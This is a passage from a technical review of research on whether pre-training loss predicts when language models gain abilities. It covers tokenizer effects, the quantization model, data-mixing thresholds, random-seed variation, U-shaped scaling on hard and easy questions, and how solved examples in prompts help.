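A developer cannot apply the figure of 2.2 to another model, partly because loss is an average per token and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 550. The loss per token is 2.2 if a model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, but 2.75 if it cuts the passage into 200.

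Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes. They usually convert the result to bits by dividing by ln 2, which gives 0.79 bits per character for both models in the example.

The training text also affects the loss, because some text is easier to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 on prose and 1.0 on program code. Its average loss is 2.26 on a collection with 10% code and 1.98 on one with 30%. Its loss would be above the threshold on the first collection and below it on the second, although its abilities are the same.

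Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public texts and correcting for the tokenizer. This makes the losses comparable, but models with equal losses may still have different abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured their models on common texts, and those trained on different collections still followed clearly different curves. A model trained mostly on textbooks may answer chemistry questions better than one trained on general web pages, even if both predict a third collection equally well.

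Comparisons of this kind can still serve as a rough guide. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and test scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. But a strong correlation does not show exactly where scores begin to rise, which is needed to locate a threshold.

### Abrupt learning under a smooth loss

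The bend at 2.2 isn't visible in the loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. "Quantization" here refers to the hypothesis that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. It is unrelated to storing numbers in fewer bits.

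They also assume that a network learns these skills in order of usefulness, which mostly means how often a skill helps to predict the training text. They further assume that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so the k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network has learned the skill it needs, and a afterwards. A network with the n most common skills then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need a skill it lacks. That share is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k greater than n, multiplied by a constant, and it is roughly proportional to n^−α. So:

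L ≈ a + constant × n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss follows a power law in N. The network learns each skill abruptly, but learning a single rare skill hardly changes the average loss. With α = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, the thousandth skill is needed about 1/1,800 as often as the first.

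The model would also explain why networks of different sizes gain an ability at the same loss, although Michaud and colleagues did not set out to show this. If all networks learn the same skills in the same order, a network's loss indicates how many skills it has, and therefore which ones. An ability that depends on the k-th skill would appear when the loss falls to the value for a network with k skills. Training on different text would change the skills' frequencies, their order and the loss threshold. Scores would climb gradually, as they do on MMLU, if a test drew on many skills spread along the sequence. The flat stretch before the climb on MMLU would need another explanation, such as a skill that nearly all the questions require.

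Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 separate subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100 random bits, was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which subtask to do, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks or the training sets grew, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The networks learned the common subtasks first. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

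The evidence from real text is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Most tokens may depend on many skills, or learning may be gradual, with no indivisible skills. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

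The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model would have to change its parameters to predict each one better, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared skill. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result only weakly supports the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how model size affects loss but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training.

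*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that models learn tasks in a common order. The average rank correlation between two models' orders is 0.86 if a task counts as learned at a score of 50%, but only 0.53 if it counts as learned when a model reaches half of its own best score. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the same capability can appear at seemingly random points in the training of Pythia models, although on average it appears earlier in larger ones. If the order of learning is partly random, a loss threshold can only be an average, and some models will acquire the ability well before or after they reach it.

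## Why can models with equal loss differ in ability?

Pre-training loss is an average, so two models can reach the same loss by being good at different things. Du and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training all their own models on the same mixture of text. Other researchers changed the text, or only the random seed, and got models with similar losses but different abilities.

### Changing the text partway through training

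In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a clear case of models with equal loss but different abilities while teaching Basque to Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained mostly on English. They continued pre-training each model in two separate runs, one on Basque text alone and one with 20% of the tokens in English.

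The table shows each model's perplexity on Basque text and its average score on four multiple-choice tests in Basque. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Guessing scores about 26% on the tests.

| Model | Basque perplexity | Basque tests | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| 7B, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| 7B, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
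| Llama 2 13B, original | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| 13B, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The comparison is cleaner at 13 billion parameters, where the model trained only on Basque predicts Basque slightly better but scores 7 points lower on the Basque tests.

The Copain scores in the last column suggest why. Copain tests in-context learning and requires no knowledge of any language. The prompt contains solved lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", and the model has to infer that the answer is the largest number. The Basque tests also put solved examples in the prompt, so a model that has become worse at using examples can fail these tests even if it has learned Basque.

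In the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Basque, Copain accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then partly recovered. The effect on the Basque tests appeared much later. The mixed run gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 (of 10,000), while the Basque-only run never rose similarly, even though the two runs had nearly identical perplexity curves.

Elhady and colleagues attribute the damage to how far the parameters moved. After 100 steps, the Basque-only model's parameters had moved seven times as far from their original values as the mixed model's. Two remedies support this explanation. Including English only in the first 1,000 steps worked as well as including it throughout. Training on Basque alone also worked if the new parameters were averaged with the old ones after every step, which slows their movement. With averaging, the 7-billion-parameter model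 scored 34.9% on the Basque tests without any further training on English. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) similarly finds that models forget less if developers mix old data back in or introduce the new data early.

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Basque with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller added set. This model kept most of its in-context learning (39.6% on Copain) and reached a perplexity of 3.68, close to that of the others, but it scored only 28.0% on the Basque tests. The researchers suggest that LoRA limited changes to the parameters too much for the model to learn Basque properly, though the perplexity barely reflects this. Keeping in-context learning therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for doing well on these tests, and it is unclear what else the LoRA model lacked.

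Elhady and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea of a loss threshold. In a sense the results do challenge it, since a developer who knew only the Basque loss would have predicted equal scores. But when the training mixture stays fixed, as it did for Du and colleagues, loss on one kind of text probably falls together with loss on other kinds, and the average loss reflects many skills. After a switch to Basque, the losses no longer fall together. The size of the effect also depends on how abrupt the switch is. Llama 3.1 8B, which could already predict Basque well, scored 54.8% after training on Basque alone and 55.8% after training on the mixture.

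### How much of the text covers a subject

The share of the training text that covers a subject can determine whether a model learns it at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They trained models from scratch on a mix of these biographies and web text, then tested whether each model could correctly complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

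Models with 70 million parameters trained on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies memorized almost none of them when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the researchers kept the share fixed and increased model size.

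Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, even though it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training pushes it to store whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the text, and that a given fact comes up with probability p within that share. Storing one more bit of information about the facts then lowers the average loss by

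r × p

The alternative is to use that bit for web text. If the loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α, where M is the capacity already used and C, A and α are constants, one more bit lowers the average loss by

(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

This second quantity shrinks as M grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Facts become worth storing only when

r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

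A small model uses all its capacity on web text and stores none of the facts. Equally common facts become worth storing at about the same model size, so accuracy jumps once the model is that large. Repetition doesn't help, because longer training increases the number of times the model sees a fact but not how common the fact is relative to the rest of the data.

The argument also implies that average loss can be a poor guide near the threshold. There, a bit lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model spends it on facts or on web text. A model that knows many of the facts could therefore have almost the same average loss as one that knows few. (This follows from the theory. The researchers did not train pairs of models to equal loss to check it.)

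When r is small, the inequality implies that a fact must make up a minimum fraction of the training text, proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested the formula with 10,000 biographies that differed in how often they appeared. They estimated from the loss on web text that α is 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a roughly similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using visits to a Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often its facts appear in the training text.

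A developer can therefore teach a model more facts by removing some from its training data. If biographies still make up the same share of the text, each remaining biography appears more often. Keeping a random half of the 1.28 million biographies raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

Real sources, such as encyclopedias, are less uniform than this because they contain both common and rare facts. These would have thresholds at different model sizes, so the average score could rise gradually. The effect isn't limited to memorised facts, since Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line between two points.

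Such thresholds could mislead developers who use small models to choose training data, because a larger model may learn a lot from a source that a small model learns nothing from.

### Chance

Even models of the same size that train on the same text can differ in ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a network could pass only if its method carried over to longer sums. (To make this feasible, the problems included hints about the position of each digit, and the networks wrote the answers backwards.)

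At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that failed. No network succeeded at the smallest sizes. Beyond those, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of the successful networks.

Gradual change of this kind can still look like a jump to someone who trains only one model per size. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success rises by 20 points from each size to the next:

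| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

With one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the scores jump cleanly once from 0% to 90%, which could happen after any of the first four sizes. There is a 41% chance that some larger model does worse than a smaller one, and a 2% chance that all five get the same score.

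Using the same seed at every model size does not remove chance, because the initial weights it produces for a large network have no meaningful relation to those for a small one. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped abruptly with size under one seed and rose almost in a straight line under another.

All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two groups, so the researchers also used a continuous score. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The networks still formed two groups.

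Another experiment, on grammar, illustrates how equal loss can hide such a difference. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the example questions in the training text fit both rules, so predicting them well does not reveal which rule a network has learned. Finding out requires test sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

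In one version of this experiment, three-layer networks scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, and the seed determined which rule they applied.

Training dozens of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model with random values, trained it on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions, and repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored near 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. When the share exceeded 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level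 reliably with only 10% practice questions.

At a share of 10%, the 0.5-billion models' losses on the MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, but the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak. This is fairly direct evidence that models can differ in an ability without a matching difference in training loss. However, the ability was rather basic. The upper group starts at chance level, so the split mainly separates models that reply with a valid option letter from models that do not, and it provides little evidence about whether chance affects how much a model knows.

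### Attention patterns in Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines the internals of models as an ability appears. It uses the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, which have ten training runs with different seeds at each size. In one test, the prompt gives a sequence of numbers, then repeats most of it, and the model has to supply the next number. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but at different points in training. Some runs at smaller sizes never did.

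In the training run the researchers plotted, the probability of the right number stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. They compared the attention heads in those checkpoints, which are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the number to copy.

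To test whether this change caused the leap, the researchers ran the earlier checkpoint but replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the later one. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the information about which tokens to attend to. The researchers chose the heads whose replacement helped most, so the experiment shows that these patterns were sufficient, but other changes might have worked too.

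An artificial task suggests why such patterns appear suddenly. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits, out of 16, was odd or even. A network that attends to only two of the three does no better than guessing, so it gets little sign that it is close. The networks learned the outputs abruptly, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, learning was smooth and almost immediate.

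Du and colleagues' three large models agreed closely even though each was a single training run. One likely reason is that most of the tests draw on many skills. A model that chance leaves weak at one skill may be strong at another, so its total score hardly changes. Chance affects a score more when every question depends on the same skill, as the Qwen2.5 results show for answering in the right format. The same would be true for a test of a narrow ability, such as carrying out one kind of cyberattack.

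### After the loss has levelled off

If ability can improve while loss stays the same, a developer cannot use loss to decide when a model has stopped learning. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost to that point. Their models learned to fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT-3 uses only the words before. The researchers measured ability by how accurately a simple classifier could recover properties of a sentence from the model's internal activity.

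The lowest possible loss on one of these collections was 3.196. A 235-million-parameter model reached 3.204 with ordinary training. A second model of the same design reached 3.206 with a training method deliberately altered to make it less useful for other tasks. The classifier was right 89.9% of the time with the first model and 83.1% with the second. Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

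Liu and colleagues found that the better models were "flatter", meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. On their measure of sharpness, the ordinary model scored 8.0 and the sabotaged one 19.3. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training keeps pushing a model towards flatter solutions after the loss has reached its minimum.

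A toy example with brackets shows why flatness might help. A network can fill in a missing bracket by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions predict perfectly, but the first is flatter and is also useful for other tasks.

This may not matter much in ordinary pre-training. The differences Liu and colleagues found were most prominent near the minimum loss, and they say that getting that close on real text is not yet computationally feasible. Du and colleagues saw no advantage for larger models over smaller ones at the same loss.

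Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report delayed improvement in OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. Grokking is a model's sudden success on new problems long after it has fitted its training examples. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, or experts. Across ten checkpoints, test scores rose after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. Over the same period, similar texts began to take more similar routes through the experts. The smoothness of the routes from layer to layer correlated with test scores at 0.92 to 0.99, while training loss had no consistent relationship with test scores.

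These results are weaker evidence against the loss account than they appear. The researchers selected texts on which the model's loss had already stopped changing, so its loss on all text may still have been falling. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, then matched these groups to training texts with similar content. This grouping could produce some of the delay between loss levelling off on the texts and the model answering the matched questions correctly. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints per subject, and the scores come from lightly instruction-tuned copies of the model, so they partly measure how well each checkpoint responded to tuning.

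### Fine-tuning after long pre-training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and a better pre-trained model does not always end up better after this further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and argue that long pre-training makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, so the same fine-tuning does more damage.

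Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute part of this difference to learning rate decay during pre-training. They find that the decay makes the model sharper, and that a sharper model forgets more during fine-tuning.

This seems to conflict with the finding that continued training makes models flatter. The learning rate may explain the difference. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the number of steps needed for a given amount of flattening grows with the inverse square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same flattening would take a hundred times as many steps, so flattening might have little effect late in training. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

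Overtraining limits what a developer can infer about a finished product from Du and colleagues' curves. It does not contradict the curves, because Du and colleagues tested their models by prompting them without fine-tuning.

### When a loss threshold can be trusted

A loss threshold is most likely to hold for models that train on the same mixture of text throughout and are tested before fine-tuning. The loss must also be measured on text that requires the skills being tested, as the Basque models show. For a narrow ability, a single training run may not be enough to establish the threshold, which is better understood as the loss at which a given proportion of runs succeed.

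It is hard to say how often these conditions fail in the largest models. Elhady and colleagues worked with complete models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but many of the other experiments used much smaller ones. The Qwen2.5 models had lost part of their original parameters, so they were relearning an ability more than learning it for the first time. In the addition and Pythia experiments, failures became rarer as models grew, which suggests that chance matters little for abilities that a large model can learn easily. It could still matter for the hardest abilities that the largest models can learn, where developers can least afford a second training run.

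## Do easy and hard questions improve in opposite directions?

A test score is an average over many questions, so it can stay flat while models get better at some questions and worse at others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern on several tests known for sudden jumps in score. They compared 56 language models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, all multiple choice, including one on arithmetic and one with questions in Persian.

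Their score depends only on how a model divides its probability among the options. Let q be the probability of the right option divided by the total probability of all the options. Then

score = −(1 − q)²

The score ranges from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has q = 0.25, so it scores −(0.75)² = −0.5625.

Wu and Lo treated a question as hard if the smaller models scored badly on it. They grouped the questions by difficulty (ten groups for MMLU) and plotted each group's score against scale. As scale increased, scores on the easy questions rose and then fell, while scores on the hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Above the threshold scale for the ability, models improved on both kinds of question and the overall score climbed.

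If this pattern is real, a developer might see scores on hard questions begin to recover while the overall score is still flat.

### Why larger models might do worse on hard questions

One of Wu and Lo's examples is an exam question that asks which option does not fit the second law of thermodynamics. Two of the wrong options got a probability of 0.29 each, and the right one got only 0.18. That gives a score of −0.67, which is worse than assigning every option the same probability. A model that knows nothing about physics has no reason to prefer a wrong option, but a somewhat better model may recognise which statements fit the law, overlook the "not", and choose a wrong option more confidently.

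Researchers had already found whole tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find such tasks, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They suggest four causes:

| Suggested cause | Example of a task | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Ending it with "fonder" |
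| The training text contains human errors | Judge an argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Calling the valid argument invalid |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Say what a beagle is *not* a type of | Answering "dog" |
| The solved examples mislead | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judging the bet by its outcome |

The beagle question is the most similar to the one on thermodynamics. It comes from a set of existing common-sense questions with "not" inserted, which reversed the right answers. Small models scored near chance. In many model families, scores fell below chance once training took more than about 10²² operations. McKenzie and colleagues think the small models could not handle the question format, while the larger ones could answer the original questions but ignored the "not".

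If this explanation is right, a still larger model might handle the negation and recover. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four falling curves into U-shaped or flat ones.

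A model can recover on a task without mastering it. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later got almost all the "if P then Q" arguments right, but it scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on changing the end of a familiar phrase. Wei, Kim and colleagues offer essentially the same explanation as the one for the beagle question, but they call it speculative and did not test it. They also point out that measuring the easier task separately would not settle whether the explanation is correct, because the two tasks can help as well as hinder each other.

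Chance in training can also produce a U-shaped curve. In the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average score fell and then rose as the networks grew wider, because a smaller share of them succeeded at intermediate widths. Among the successful networks, scores improved steadily with width. Most models in a comparison like Wu and Lo's were trained only once, so the data cannot show whether chance had a similar effect there.

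McKenzie and colleagues note that a wrong answer key would also produce inverse scaling. For example, swapping "true" and "false" in a set of simple questions would make better models score worse. They therefore had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and agreement with the key was at least 98%. Mistakes in the key matter more when researchers sort questions by difficulty, because incorrectly marked questions are likely to end up in the hard groups.

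### Why larger models might do worse on easy questions

Getting worse at easy questions is harder to explain. Wu and Lo compare it to double descent, in which a network's performance on new data improves with size, then worsens, then improves again. The dip usually comes when the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. A network of that size may have to fit the noise in the data with an irregular function, while a larger one can find a smoother solution.

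The two curves have similar shapes, but the usual cause of double descent does not obviously apply here. The small language models in such comparisons train on far more text than they could fit exactly. Their pre-training loss also falls smoothly as they grow, whereas a network in the dip would normally get worse at predicting new data of the kind it trained on.

### Confident guessing could produce the same curves

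Wu and Lo calculated difficulty from the same small models whose curves they then plotted. This can create the pattern even if the models know nothing. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of questions with A, B, C and D as the right answer. Three models ignore the questions entirely and differ only in how strongly they prefer the letter A:

| Invented model | Probability of A | Probability of each other option | Score when A is right | Score when A is wrong | Average score |
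|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

Questions whose right answer is A have the highest average score across the three models, so they count as easy and the rest count as hard. As the models get larger, scores on the easy questions rise and then fall, scores on the hard ones fall and then rise, and the overall average hardly changes. This happens even though the questions are equally difficult and none of the models has learned anything. If still larger models learned the answers, scores on both groups would rise together, as they do in Wu and Lo's plots.

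Some of their own examples look like the second half of this table. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters was confidently right on questions classed as easy and confidently wrong on those classed as hard. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia was closer to even guessing on both. Du and colleagues' models similarly became less overconfident before their loss reached the MMLU threshold.

One way to test this explanation is to calculate difficulty from one set of models and plot the curves for another. If every model guesses in its own way, the sorting will be meaningless for the second set, and the curves for easy and hard questions will coincide. If the curves still separate, the models must have something in common. The questions may really differ in difficulty, or the models may share a preference for the letter A. Shuffling the options would remove the effect of a letter preference, but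 neither check would rule out a shared tendency to overlook the word "not".

Independent luck probably can't explain the pattern, because much of it cancels out when averaged over many models. Suppose 25 models guess independently and with equal confidence, and their scores roughly follow a bell curve. The tenth of the questions with the highest average scores would then be only about a third of a single model's standard deviation above the overall average. Shared habits are a more serious concern because they don't cancel out, and models from one family, such as Pythia, may share habits because they train on the same text.

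Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on the ARC science questions or on HellaSwag. When they scored the models by ordinary accuracy, the hard groups no longer showed a U. The accuracy result is weaker evidence against the pattern than it seems, because accuracy does not change when the probability falls for an option that was never the model's first choice.

The result also depends on how the score treats probability outside the options. Suppose a model gives 2% to the right option, 1% to each of three wrong ones, and the other 95% to words outside the options. The right option has 40% of the probability given to the options, so the model scores −0.36, although it would rarely answer with any of the four letters. If the score used the original 2% instead, it would be −0.96. The fall on the arithmetic and Persian tasks disappeared with this second kind of score, possibly because larger models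 learn to answer with one of the options, which raises the probability of the right option along with the others and hides a shift toward a wrong one. But the disappearance also means that the total probability of the right answer was not falling on these two tasks.

### Measuring difficulty on other models

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations, offers a way to measure difficulty on one set of models and use it for another. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, both on the same scale. A third number, d, describes how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. Then

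probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

If z = 2 and d = 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, one with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 4 has an 88% chance.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied this method to 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulties from existing models, then used 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

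This design avoids judging difficulty by the same model whose improvement is being measured. However, it cannot reveal a U-shaped curve on its own, because under the formula the chance of a right answer can only rise steadily with ability (or fall steadily, if d is negative). To test Wu and Lo's claim this way, one would have to look for questions on which weaker and stronger models both do better than the formula predicts while models in between do worse.

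*CurveShift* (2026) estimates the ability of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, from easy and medium tasks only. Newer agents did better on hard tasks than these estimates predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds, which would raise a predicted success rate of 20% to 27%. This result assumes that hard tasks separate strong agents from weak ones as sharply as the other tasks do. If they did so about a fifth more sharply, the extra gain would vanish. Agents improved on both easy and hard tasks here, but a single ability score can miss differences in how fast they improve on each.

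The closest thing to an independent test of Wu and Lo's pattern is *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a 2025 ByteDance paper by Xu, Chen and colleagues. They trained a series of models of increasing size and had each answer every question 100 times. For most questions, the share of right answers rose steadily with model size. They then grouped questions whose shares rose in a similar way and set aside the groups that showed no reliable trend. From the remaining groups, they predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 percentage points. They had not used that model's results to form the groups.

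These results suggest that most questions don't follow a U-shaped or inverted-U curve, but they don't rule out the pattern on multiple-choice tests like MMLU. Some of the benchmarks require a model to write out its answer. Small models almost never produce the right one by luck, so their accuracy starts near zero and can't fall much before it rises. On a question with four options, accuracy can fall from the 25% expected from guessing to zero before it recovers.

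*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) also estimated how common such questions are. It compared larger and smaller models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and found 115 questions on which the larger models did worse. These made up 3.9% of the questions from MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and 11.3% of those from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The paper describes the effect on these questions as very large, but it has the same problem as Wu and Lo. If researchers pick the questions on which larger models did worse and then measure the gap on the same results, some of the gap will be luck.

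### Forecasting from the two curves

Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast scores above the threshold, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into an easy group and a hard group.
2. Fit a separate polynomial to each group's scores, using only models below the threshold.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy.

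The last step is an approximation, because the score does not determine accuracy. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

The method was tested on MMLU, the arithmetic task and the Persian task. Berti and colleagues report that it predicted the rise in scores better than the usual approach of fitting an S-shaped curve to the overall scores. While the overall scores are flat, they give the curve little information about a later rise, but the scores on easy and hard questions are already changing.

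But the method depends on a threshold that Wu and Lo set by hand for each task, when they could already see the larger models' scores. A developer who has trained only small models does not know where the threshold is. If they set it too low, the fit leaves out the models whose scores on hard questions begin to recover. If they set it too high, the fit includes models that already have the ability, which leaves less to forecast.

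The choice of polynomial also partly determines the forecast. Wu and Lo used a polynomial of degree 2 for the hard questions and one of degree 5 for the easy ones, to suit the shapes of the curves. A degree-2 polynomial is a parabola, so once it turns upwards it keeps rising at an increasing rate. It will therefore predict a recovery on any task where the scores dip and start to turn, including tasks where larger models stay below chance. A degree-5 polynomial can change direction up to four times, and beyond the data it may rise or fall steeply depending on small differences between the models used for the fit. In Wu and Lo's checks, some other degrees and cutoffs gave poor forecasts.

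Berti and colleagues also criticise the method for relying on results available only in retrospect, and they doubt that the pattern seen in multiple-choice tests extends to tasks where a model writes its own answer. A fairer test would fix the threshold rule and the degrees on some tasks, then forecast others before anyone sees the larger models' scores.

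## Why do solved examples and step-by-step prompts help some models and not others?

Solved examples in a prompt show the model what the task is, which answers are possible and how to write them. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fourth with no label. A model that continues the pattern will reply with one of those two words. Without the examples, it might summarize the review instead. A chain of thought, by contrast, helps by letting the model work out an answer in writing before it gives one.

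Models seem to use solved examples largely as a guide to format. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave an instruction-tuned GPT-3 mathematics problems preceded by solved multiple-choice questions about common sense. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems that are also multiple choice, these examples raised the score from 22.4% to 31.9%, and algebra examples raised it to 39.0%. On MultiArith, where the problems are arithmetic word problems with plain numbers as answers, the common-sense examples raised the score from 17.7% to only 27.0%, while arithmetic examples raised it to 88.2%.

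Solved examples can help even when their reasoning is invalid. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that on *BIG-Bench Hard*, a selection of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, examples with illogical reasoning helped almost as much as examples with sound reasoning. The examples may mainly prompt the model to write out steps, which it does using what it learned in training.

### One problem answered two ways

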